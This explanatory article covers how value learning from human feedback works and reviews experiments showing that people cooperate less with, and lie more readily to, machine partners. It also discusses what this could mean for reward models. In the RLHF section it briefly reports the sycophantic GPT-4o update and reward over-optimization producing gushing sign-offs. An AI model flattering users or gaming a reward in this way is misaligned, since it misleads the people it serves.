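# What human behavior toward machines implies for learning values from interaction data

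## How machines learn values from people, and what they assume about behavior

Value learning is the branch of machine learning that uses what people do and say to try to work out what they want. Nobody has written a formula for helpfulness or considerate driving, so developers collect human choices and judgments and fit a model to them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train one model to predict which outputs people approve of, then train an AI system to produce outputs that the first model rates highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT.

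Every method for learning values from people's behavior needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's values produce that behavior. The usual assumption is simple and doesn't depend on whom the person is dealing with. This may matter because people often treat machines differently from how they treat other people.

In a hypothetical experiment, a person receives $10 to divide with a stranger and gives away $5. The next day the partner is a computer program, and the person keeps all $10. A learning system trained only on the second choice will infer that this person puts no weight on what others get. If it then acts for that person among other people, it will act more selfishly than the person would. But the person may have kept the $10 because a program can't spend money, so keeping it deprived nobody.

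Real experiments show milder versions of this. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to cooperate as much as humans do, but cooperated less with them than with humans. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that this pattern does not hold in every culture. Many studies have examined how people behave toward machines, but hardly any have directly tested whether that behavior distorts the feedback companies use to train current models.

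### The records that machines learn from

Interaction data are records of what people choose, say or rate while dealing with an AI system. The most deliberate kind is the comparison, in which a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training commonly uses only which answer was preferred. These judgments, when given for training, are called preference data. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce most of the preference data for popular language models, and lists as an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values. Ordinary users also contribute. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers side by side and asked them to choose one.

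Ratings score one answer at a time, with one to five points, a thumb up or down, or a heart. They are easy to collect, but few people give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. The hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used one to end a conversation warmly.

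Users give feedback without being asked when they complain or request a clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of chat logs for such remarks and trained models on them. Using the content of the remarks improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Systems can also learn from choices they observe while a person is busy with something else. The coding tool Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab or rejects by continuing to type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training the suggestion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on these choices. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, train Cursor's larger coding model on users' responses and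 can release a new version every five hours. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained models to predict, among other things, whether a user would continue a chat within ten minutes. But they found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward.

These records differ in how much they reflect the way people treat machines. A labeler who compares two answers judges a machine's output but shares nothing with the machine. When someone haggles with a sales bot or cuts in front of a self-driving car, the record captures how that person treats a machine.

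### RLHF, step by step

The modern method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The agent learned a score from these choices instead of receiving one from its environment.

For language models the procedure has three steps. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests and doesn't merely continue the text. Next they collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives a single number, the reward, for any answer to any prompt. The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For two answers A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

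$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so about 73 labelers in 100 should pick A. With a difference of 2 it would be 88 in 100, and with no difference, 50. Training works backwards from the picks. If 73 labelers in 100 chose A, the best-fitting difference is about 1. In practice, training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction, and a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself.

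In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This amplifies whatever raises the score, including traits nobody wanted. Han and colleagues added a model that predicts hearts to Meta's usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. At the highest weight they tried, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, while helpfulness and safety scores slipped. They also warn that optimizing too hard for this reward produces answers that repeatedly end with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o with several changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes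 the problem to the combination of changes and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. These cases don't show that people treat machines selfishly, but they do show how easily a quirk in the feedback can affect the trained system's behavior.

RLHF is now one of three main methods used in this stage of training, according to Lambert. The others are imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. AI models now supply some of the preference data, though the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

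### Inferring goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from people's behavior instead of from labelers' judgments, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person demonstrates a path that goes around the rug and ends at a goal. Of all the paths the person could have taken, this one makes sense if they want to reach the goal and keep off the rug, so the robot discards the rewards under which the rug is good or the goal is bad. The robot would have learned only about the rug from a comparison between two paths that both end at the goal. But to learn more from the demonstration, it must guess which alternatives the person had in mind. The RLHF literature rarely mentions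 this older field even though the two problems are closely related, which Lambert attributes to RLHF having developed through engineering.

### Values plus random error

Jeon and colleagues showed how closely. They wrote comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even the act of switching a robot off as one kind of event: a person picks an option $c$ from a set, with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward,

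$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, r(c)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost never errs. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. Switching off the robot counts as preferring that it stand still rather than do whatever it was about to do.

In words, behavior equals values plus random error. The 2017 paper handled part of the error by assuming a fixed 10% chance that a person picks at random, according to Vitalab's 2024 reading note on it, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior", and adds that moral, social and financial considerations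 often constrain what people do.

The formula includes the reward and the noise, but it accounts for the partner's identity or the presence of an audience only if a designer writes them into the description of the options. Suppose a designer leaves out the partner's identity, and a person chooses whether to give up 2 points so that a partner gets 6. The person's altruism weight, $w$, is how much they value one point for the partner relative to one point for themselves, so giving changes their reward by $-2 + 6w$. If $w$ is 0.5 when the partner is human, the change is $+1$, and the person gives 73% of the time. If the same person doesn't care at all about a program's points, the change is $-2$, and they give 12% of the time. A system that learns only from the choices made toward the program will estimate $w$ at about zero, and it will use that estimate for human partners too unless it has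 information to the contrary.

More data of the same kind won't help. Random errors cancel out over many choices, but a million more choices toward the program would only make the estimate of zero more precise. Researchers know the assumption is rough even when the partner isn't a machine. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, notes that preferences drift during labeling and depend on framing. The way people treat machines is a more worrying departure from the assumption if it pushes most people's choices in the same direction.

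### Three ways the assumption can fail

People may care less about a machine partner than about a human one. If so, the data accurately show that a person gives the program's points little weight, but a system makes a mistake if it applies that estimate to dealings between people. This problem clearly affects records of conduct. It applies much less clearly to preference data, where the labeler has nothing to share.

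People may also act to teach the machine. Someone might normally accept a program's offer of $1 out of $10, but refuse it if they know the program will learn from their answer (researchers can call this training awareness), since refusing may lead to fairer offers later. A system that treats the refusal as an ordinary choice will overestimate how much the person normally minds a low offer. It is debatable whether this is a distortion, because the refusal may be a better guide to how the person wants machines to behave than acceptance would have been.

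People may also give strategic feedback, misreporting their preferences to steer the trained system. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people express it, so a labeler who mildly favors short answers, and would truthfully pick them 73% of the time, can appear to favor them strongly by picking them every time. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of labelers who misreport to promote narratives they agree with, and point out that existing methods typically assume honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns of incentives to report strategically when preferences differ between groups. Unlike the person who refuses the dollar to teach a lesson, a labeler who exaggerates usually gives up nothing, which makes this behavior harder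 to spot.

### The games that experimenters use

Most of the evidence on how people treat machines comes from economic games, in which participants make choices for real money. Five of these games recur in the research. The payoffs below for the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma come from Karpus and colleagues, who paid two cents per point. The other numbers are typical illustrations.

| Game | Rules | What a purely selfish player does |
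|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum, say $10, with a partner who has no say. | Keeps everything. |
| Ultimatum | One player proposes a division. The partner accepts it, or rejects it and both get nothing. | As responder, accepts any offer above zero. As proposer, offers as little as the partner will accept. |
| Trust | The first player stops, and both get 30 points, or continues. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with 0 for the first player. | As second player, takes the 100. As first player, continues only if the second seems likely to share. |
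| Prisoner's dilemma | Both choose at the same time. If both cooperate, each gets 70; if both defect, each gets 30; a lone defector gets 100 and the cooperator 0. | Defects, whatever the other does. |
| Public goods | Four players each hold 20 tokens and may put any number into a pool. The pool grows by 60%, and all four share it equally. | Contributes nothing, because each token put in returns only 0.4 to its owner, although all would end with 32 if everyone gave everything. |

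In another version of the trust game, the first player chooses how much of a sum to send, the experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the second player chooses how much to return.

Some of these games give clearer evidence about values than others. In the dictator game, the partner can't respond, so generosity has little to do with fear or strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person may defect out of greed or because they expect the other player to defect. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to ask for predictions as well as choices, as Karpus and colleagues did. In the trust game, the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain taking the 100.

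A further problem arises when the partner is a machine, because a machine has no use for its winnings. In some experiments, the machine's points go to no one. In others, the experimenters pay the money to an institution or to a human beneficiary, a person who receives what the machine earns. A participant who keeps everything is therefore doing something different in each set-up, even though the recorded choice looks the same.

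### The warning from 2021

In experiments by Karpus and colleagues, AI agents copied choices that people had earlier made in such games with other people. The researchers suggested that later machines might learn from their own dealings with humans, come to expect less cooperation, and cooperate less themselves. Karpus and colleagues would blame people for that rather than the algorithms.

In the proposed loop, a machine that predicts people will exploit it has a reason to cooperate less. A reward model would instead misjudge what people value, and that error could spread to situations where the partner is not a machine. Both outcomes were conjecture in the 2021 paper, because none of its nine experiments trained a machine on how participants had treated it.

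## Experiments comparing human and machine partners

People usually cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human. This drop, called the machine penalty, can arise in at least two ways, and a system that infers values from behavior has to distinguish them. People may distrust the machine and hold back to protect themselves, in which case their choices are weak evidence of how much they care what the partner gets. Or they may expect the machine to cooperate and then take advantage of it more readily than they would of a person. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation, and they designed their nine experiments to tell it apart from distrust.

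### How the nine experiments worked

In 2019 and 2020, the researchers recruited 1,975 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game, once, with an anonymous partner, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate. Participants earned 50 cents for taking part and up to $2 more from the game.

Participants with a machine partner read, "The other participant is AI: artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices." Most also read that its developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The software copied the choices people had made with each other, so human and AI partners behaved alike on average and only the label differed. The researchers also added a wait of 2 or 10 seconds before play, because people matched with a human sometimes had to wait for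 one.

In the first eight experiments, participants also predicted what their partner would do. If distrust causes the machine penalty, people should predict less cooperation from an AI than from a human. If exploitation causes it, they should predict equal cooperation from both but cooperate less with the AI.

The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs given earlier. Chicken changes two of the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A lone cooperator gets 20 points instead of nothing, and if both players defect, each gets nothing instead of 30. In the stag hunt, each player gets 100 if both cooperate. A defector gets 50 whatever the other player does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

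Karpus and colleagues invented the fifth game, Reciprocity, to create an unmistakable act of kindness. Player one can end the game or pass the move to player two, who can also end it or pass it back. If both pass, player one either takes all four stars, worth 50 cents each, or splits them evenly. Player two can't earn more by passing than by ending the game, and risks getting nothing. If player one then takes all four stars, they are exploiting a partner who has just done them a favor.

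### Equal expectations, unequal treatment

In the trust game, 75% of second movers repaid a human's trust and 34% repaid an AI's. They had expected about the same from both, with 79% predicting that a human first mover would cooperate and 83% predicting that an AI would. The gaps were smaller in the other games.

| Game and role | Predicted that the partner would cooperate (human / AI) | Cooperated (with human / with AI) | Does defecting against a cooperator pay? |
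|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% | No |
| Trust, second mover | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% | Yes |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% | No |
| Reciprocity, last move | Not asked | 43% / 22% | Yes |

None of the differences in predictions was statistically significant. Cooperation with the AI was clearly lower only where a player could profit by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. First movers in the trust game couldn't do this, and they trusted the AI as much as they trusted people. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 73% and 57% in chicken. Fear of betrayal doesn't explain the lower cooperation with AI in this group, since they all expected their partner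 to cooperate.

The evidence is much stronger for some games than for others. If the partner's identity made no difference, a gap as large as the one among second movers in the trust game would turn up about once in six million tries. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken only just reached significance, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.025, and Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers had predicted the direction, but they publicly registered their plans in advance only for experiments 5 to 9, and both results come from earlier experiments. Either result alone would be weak evidence, but both are more convincing alongside the results from the trust game and Reciprocity.

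Experiments 5 to 8 repeated the trust game and chicken with 636 new people and different descriptions of the AI, including one in which its earnings went to an institution. Second movers in the trust game still exploited the AI. In chicken, people cooperated with the AI more than in the earlier experiments. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution and goodwill during the COVID-19 pandemic. All 636 people had AI partners, so the experiments provided no new human comparison to help separate these explanations.

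### Guilt, and what the choices say about altruism

After each game, participants rated six emotions on a scale from 0 to 6. The difference between human and AI partners was greatest for guilt among people who had taken all four stars in Reciprocity. Those who had done this to an AI reported significantly less guilt than those who had done it to a person. In written explanations, participants more often gave selfish reasons for cooperating with an AI and mutual benefit as the reason for cooperating with a human.

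The altruism weight, $w$, roughly shows what a learning system would infer from these results. A second mover who repays trust gives up 30 points so that the partner gets 70. If altruism were the only motive, repaying would be worthwhile for anyone with $w$ above 30/70, or about 0.43. Leaving random error aside, three quarters of people pass that threshold when the partner is human, but only a third do when it is an AI. A system trained only on the AI games would infer that most people are fairly selfish.

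Reciprocity shows that a single weight is too simple even for human partners. When player one splits the stars, they give up two and the partner gains two, so a single weight explains the choice only if $w$ is at least 1. Hardly anyone values a stranger's money as much as their own, yet 43% split the stars with a human. They may have wanted to repay a kindness or to avoid an unequal result.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that one or both of these motives may weaken with machines. People may not mind coming out ahead of a program. They may also see cooperation between humans as each side giving up something it could have taken. A machine that does what its programmers built it to do hasn't given anything up, so there is nothing to repay. The experiments didn't test these explanations against each other.

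### Could people simply want to beat the machine?

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator both earns more money and puts the defector ahead, so people who defect against an AI might do it for the money or because they enjoy beating it. The stag hunt separates these motives, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate can beat the partner only by earning less. If both cooperate, each earns 100 points. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 points, and the partner gets nothing.

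Few people took that deal. Cooperation was 86% with humans and 80% with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, the rates were 98% and 91%, and Karpus and colleagues attribute this gap to lower confidence that the AI would cooperate. They conclude that a desire to outperform machines can't be the main reason for the machine penalty.

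However, the stag hunt rules out only a strong wish to win. To defect against an expected cooperator, a person has to value each point of lead more than a point of earnings. Someone who would give up 10 points to finish 50 ahead would still cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives that same person both the lead and extra money, so a mild wish to win could still add to the gap in the other games.

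People also don't seem to treat AI as they treat members of a rival group. Earlier research with the same games found that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but these participants expected as much cooperation from AI as from humans.

Repaying trust cost a second mover only 60 cents and gave the partner $1.40. With a week's wages at stake, people might exploit humans too, which would shrink the gap. The participants and their human partners were also all Mechanical Turk workers, who may favor one another, as Karpus and colleagues note. Some of the gap could therefore reflect loyalty among workers, which a sample from the general public might not show. And 48% of the people who logged in failed the comprehension tests, so the results come from an unusually attentive group.

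### Lying to a machine

People's honesty could also change when they interact with a machine. This bears more directly on feedback, because a labeler's job is to report truthfully. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, studied honesty with coin tosses. Students in Zurich flipped a coin ten times at home and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each success they reported. Nobody could check an individual's report.

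The researchers could still estimate cheating across a group, because half of all honest flips succeed. If a group reports successes at a rate $p$, and nobody lies to their own disadvantage, the share of failed flips that people misreported is

$$m = 2p - 1$$

Suppose a group makes 100 flips and reports 62 successes. About 50 of the flips really succeeded, so people lied about 12 of the 50 failures, or 24%.

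In the first experiment, 468 students reported their results in one of four ways. Some reported to an experimenter, either on a Skype call without video or by typing in a chat. Others reported to a machine, either through an online form or by calling an automated system that played the experimenter's recorded voice. The cheating rates were about 8% for the call, 12% for the chat, 23% for the form and 20% for the recorded voice. The threefold increase that Maréchal and colleagues emphasize is between the call and the form. Combining the two human conditions and the two machine conditions gives a smaller ratio, which the University of Michigan School of Information reports as 9% against 22%.

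Students cheated less when they dealt with a person, whether or not they heard a voice. They cheated about as much with the recording as with the silent form, and about as little in the typed chat as on the phone. Maréchal and colleagues ran the call and form conditions twice, a year apart, and got nearly identical results.

In every condition the lie cost the experimenters money and the machine nothing, so the difference can't come from people caring less about a machine's winnings. The conditions differed in whether a person heard the lie. Maréchal and colleagues think people worry about looking dishonest, and the pattern of reports fits. Honest flipping produces eight or more successes about 5.5% of the time. Of the students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed such a suspicious result, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes, which look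 more believable, were about equally common in both groups.

In a second experiment, new students first reported a set of flips under identical conditions, then chose between the call and the form for another set. They split almost evenly, but students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in the first set. If people can choose how they give feedback, the impersonal channel may attract less honest people as well as make people less honest.

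The recorded voice dates from 2014 and only asked for results. More capable machines may have a different effect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or a digital avatar that signaled awareness of the situation than they did alone, even when the machine couldn't intervene.

### Unfair offers from computers

In the ultimatum game, the machine may instead treat the person badly. Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to proposals for splitting $10. Ten offers supposedly came from people they had just met and ten came from a computer. The researchers had fixed all the offers in advance, and the two sets were identical.

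Everyone accepted the even splits. Participants rejected about half of the $2 offers and about 60% of the $1 offers from humans, but rejected the same offers from a computer significantly less often. Unfair offers from humans also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, than unfair offers from a computer. Sanfey and colleagues infer that people react more emotionally to unfairness from a person.

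People accepted offers from a computer that they would have punished a human for making, which suggests that they don't simply treat machines worse. But a purely selfish player would also accept any positive offer, so the result fits a broader pattern in which people pay less attention to fairness when their partner is a machine.

In *The Ultimatum game as measurement tool for anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2013), by contrast, Torta, van Dijk and colleagues reported that participants rejected more offers from a computer than from a human or a robot. The scanner experiment included only 38 offers of $2 and 38 of $1 from each kind of partner, so chance may explain part of the disagreement, and differences in set-up may explain the rest. A value-learning system trained on how people respond to computers' offers would underestimate their dislike of unfair treatment by humans if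 Sanfey and colleagues are right, and overestimate it if Torta and colleagues are.

### Five decades of computer players

Economists used computer players in experiments long before they took an interest in AI. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviews 90 such experiments, and a journal version, *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, appeared in 2021. March left out experiments that deceived participants, a rule that would exclude the scanner study. March concludes that people generally act "more selfish and more rational" with computers, and often learn to exploit them even when they know little about how the computers work.

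The most useful numbers come from public goods games, in which people can contribute to a common pool but would earn more by keeping everything. Some contributors might be generous, and others might have misunderstood the game. To separate these explanations, economists had people play with computers whose contributions they had fixed in advance and whose earnings went to no participant, so contributing could neither help another player nor encourage others to give. People contributed about half as much as they did with human partners.

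Researchers usually conclude that confusion explains about half of what people contribute in ordinary games. March adds that some people who contributed when playing with computers may have wanted to be generous to the experimenter, who keeps the computers' earnings, and that simpler instructions reduce the confusion. For learning values, the difference between what people contribute with humans and with computers is a better measure of generosity than either amount alone. People who contribute when playing with humans may only have misread the rules, and those who keep their tokens when playing with computers may still be generous to humans.

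Playing with machines may also change how people treat each other afterwards. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2002), which March describes, people bargained with computers that followed the strategy standard theory predicts for selfish players. Participants moved closer to that strategy and kept playing that way when they later faced other people. If such effects are common, interaction data could capture habits that people picked up from machines.

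The "more rational" part of March's conclusion needs qualifying because many of the computers followed the theoretically optimal strategy, and the experimenters often explained it to participants. It is easier to play well when you know what the other side will do. In one comparison of simulated asset markets, mispricing fell by half when a single person traded with computers, knowing that they followed the optimal strategy. This drop may have little to do with attitudes to machines. When Chen and colleagues (2018) instead programmed computers to imitate the human players in a matching market, people behaved no differently toward the computers than toward humans. Few of the 90 experiments set out to measure how people's behavior changes when a computer replaces a human.

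### The pooled evidence

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison of human and machine partners in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They included only experiments in which both partners had the same role and performed equally well, though voice and appearance could differ. Their meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 146 studies and covers 23 types of response.

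To put different measures on one scale, they used Hedges' $g$, which expresses the gap between two group averages in standard deviations:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4N-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{machine}}-\bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups and $N$ is the total number of people. The term in brackets corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect size in small samples and is close to 1 in large ones. If people in a dictator game give $3.00 on average to a human and $1.70 to a machine, with a standard deviation of $2, then $g$ is about −0.65. By convention, a magnitude of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

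| Type of response | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behavior, such as sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as moral acts and guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Trust shown in behavior | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust people report | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic economic behavior | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

A $g$ of −0.65 means that the average person with a machine partner is less generous than roughly 74% of people with a human partner, if generosity follows a bell curve. The results for trust and guilt match what Karpus and colleagues found, which is that people trust machines about as much as humans but feel less obliged to treat machines well. People also see machines as less capable of intentional action ($g$ = −0.71, though studies varied widely), which fits the idea that a machine's cooperation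 isn't a sacrifice anyone needs to repay.

The last row complicates the claim that people are more rational, or more strategic, with machines. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between human and machine partners in strategic economic behavior, which they define as deliberate choices in games where players anticipate and react to each other. In their Bayesian analysis, the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. When a machine plays as a human would, people seem to play against it much as they would against a human. March's more rational players may have been responding to more predictable computers.

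This doesn't settle the matter. By the same definition, strategic choices can reflect fairness and reciprocity as well as calculation, so changes in different directions could partly cancel out. But the results varied only moderately between studies, so any canceling probably wasn't large.

Multiplying the log odds ratio by 0.55, a standard conversion, puts the percentages from Karpus and colleagues on roughly the same scale. The gap is about −1.0 for second movers in the trust game and −0.55 in Reciprocity, but only about −0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where players chose without knowing the other's move. Even that gap is larger than the pooled result for strategic behavior. The order makes sense, since the machine penalty is largest when the partner has already cooperated and the player only has to decide whether to share.

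The pooled results suggest that a human model should represent the difference between human and machine partners as a change in rewards, because people give less weight to a machine partner's outcome. If people instead reasoned more carefully with machines, the difference would appear as a higher $\beta$, the reliability of their choices in the formula from the previous section.

The figure for prosocial behavior is based on only nine studies, and the one for moral engagement on eight. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the machines in their analysis followed fixed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden human operator. Most of the experiments involved a single encounter, in a laboratory or online, with participants mainly from Western countries. People who talk to the same chatbot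 every day may have come to treat it more like a person, or may have grown used to giving it orders, and these data can't show which. None of the 23 types of response was feedback given to train a system.

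## What makes the gap between human and machine partners grow or vanish

American second movers in the trust game repaid a human's trust 41 percentage points more often than an AI's. Other experiments have found gaps of 7 to 13 points, no gap, and in one case slightly more cooperation with the machine. Designers who want a learning system to adjust for this gap need to know what makes it large or small.

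In games with many rounds, people may stand to gain more or less by cooperating with a machine than with a person. Like distrust, this difference can change their choices without changing the altruism weight, $w$, and in a record of choices it can look just like a change in $w$.

### Who gets the machine's money

The simplest explanation for the gap is that a machine has no use for its winnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025) tested this in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. They reviewed the instructions from more than 160 experiments and found that researchers differed widely in how they handled the machine's earnings and what they told participants about them. They then compared these arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants showed substantially stronger social preferences and reciprocated more when they knew that a person would receive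 the machine's payoff than when they knew that nobody would.

Participants who received no information about where the money went showed only weak social preferences toward the machine. This condition is probably the closest to everyday use, since a customer haggling with a sales bot seldom thinks about who profits. After a follow-up study with 150 people, von Schenk and colleagues concluded that people form self-serving beliefs about machine payoffs, such as that the money goes to no one.

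These beliefs create a problem for value learning. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability $p$ that somebody will receive the machine's points. Each point then counts for $pw$ instead of $w$. In the earlier example, a person with $w = 0.5$ could give up 2 points so that the partner gets 6, which changes their reward by

$$-2 + 6pw$$

If the person is sure that a human benefits, they give 73% of the time. They give 38% of the time if they think the chance is 50%, and 12% if they are sure that nobody benefits. Someone half as generous ($w = 0.25$) who is certain that a human benefits would also give 38% of the time, because $pw$ is 0.25 in both cases, so the choices alone can't distinguish the two people.

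Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that the gap can remain even when a real person receives the machine's earnings, so the missing beneficiary isn't the whole explanation. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in pairs, and both members of each pair received real money. ChatGPT could decide for one of them, either by random draw or because that person chose to delegate. Where the use of AI was transparent, the other player made two decisions in each game, one in case a human was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was.

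| Decision | Partner decides personally | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: trusts the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: makes the most common choice | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Part of this gap comes from distrust, and adding a human beneficiary doesn't remove that distrust. Dvorak's participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and they cooperated less with it even in the stag hunt, where exploiting a partner brings no gain. Participants in the 2021 experiments by Karpus and colleagues didn't show this distrust, but most of them had read a description of the AI, whereas Dvorak's participants had to guess how ChatGPT would play.

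But distrust can't explain everything. Second movers in the trust game also returned less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, and participants reported caring less about equality when the AI decided. These effects were small. Ultimatum offers fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and second movers' returns by about 0.14, compared with a gap of 0.65 for prosocial behavior in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues. The experiments differ in many ways, but this difference is what one would expect if having a human beneficiary removed much of the gap but not all of it.

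Dvorak and colleagues also tried personalizing the AI. Participants answered seven either-or questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as a person with those preferences would. The other players knew this but treated the personalized AI no better than the unpersonalized one. They didn't seem to be punishing people for handing over the decision, since they were about as prosocial when a random draw had assigned it to ChatGPT.

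*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with an artificial agent that played the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a human. In one-shot games, people cooperated with the agent as readily as with other humans. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate.

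These results conflict less than they seem to. Von Schenk and colleagues compared machines that earned money for someone with machines that didn't. The other two teams compared a human partner with a machine that earned money for someone. People can be more generous to a machine when it earns money for someone and still be less generous to it than they would be to a human.

Results for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma do conflict. Only Dvorak and colleagues found a gap, and it was just 7 points. An experiment that assigned separate groups to human and machine partners would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and few laboratory experiments are that large. Dvorak and colleagues also asked people to decide for both kinds of partner side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

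The gap that Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found in repeated games is harder to explain. Repetition may give people time to learn how far they can take advantage of a machine. That explanation would fit March's conclusion that people often learn to exploit computer players, but neither source tests it.

### Guilt in the United States and Japan

Some people cooperate with machines even when no one benefits. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the original experiments. They used the same instructions, translated into Japanese, and paid comparable amounts. Nobody received the AI's points, and the researchers never suggested that anyone would.

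| Share who cooperated (with human / with AI) | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% / 78% | 68% / 79% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% / 34% | 66% / 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% / 36% | 41% / 42% |

Second movers in Japan repaid trust far more often than Americans did when their partner was an AI, but the two countries didn't differ significantly when the partner was human. A system that learned only from the games with AI would infer that people in Japan care much more about others than Americans do, which the games between humans don't support.

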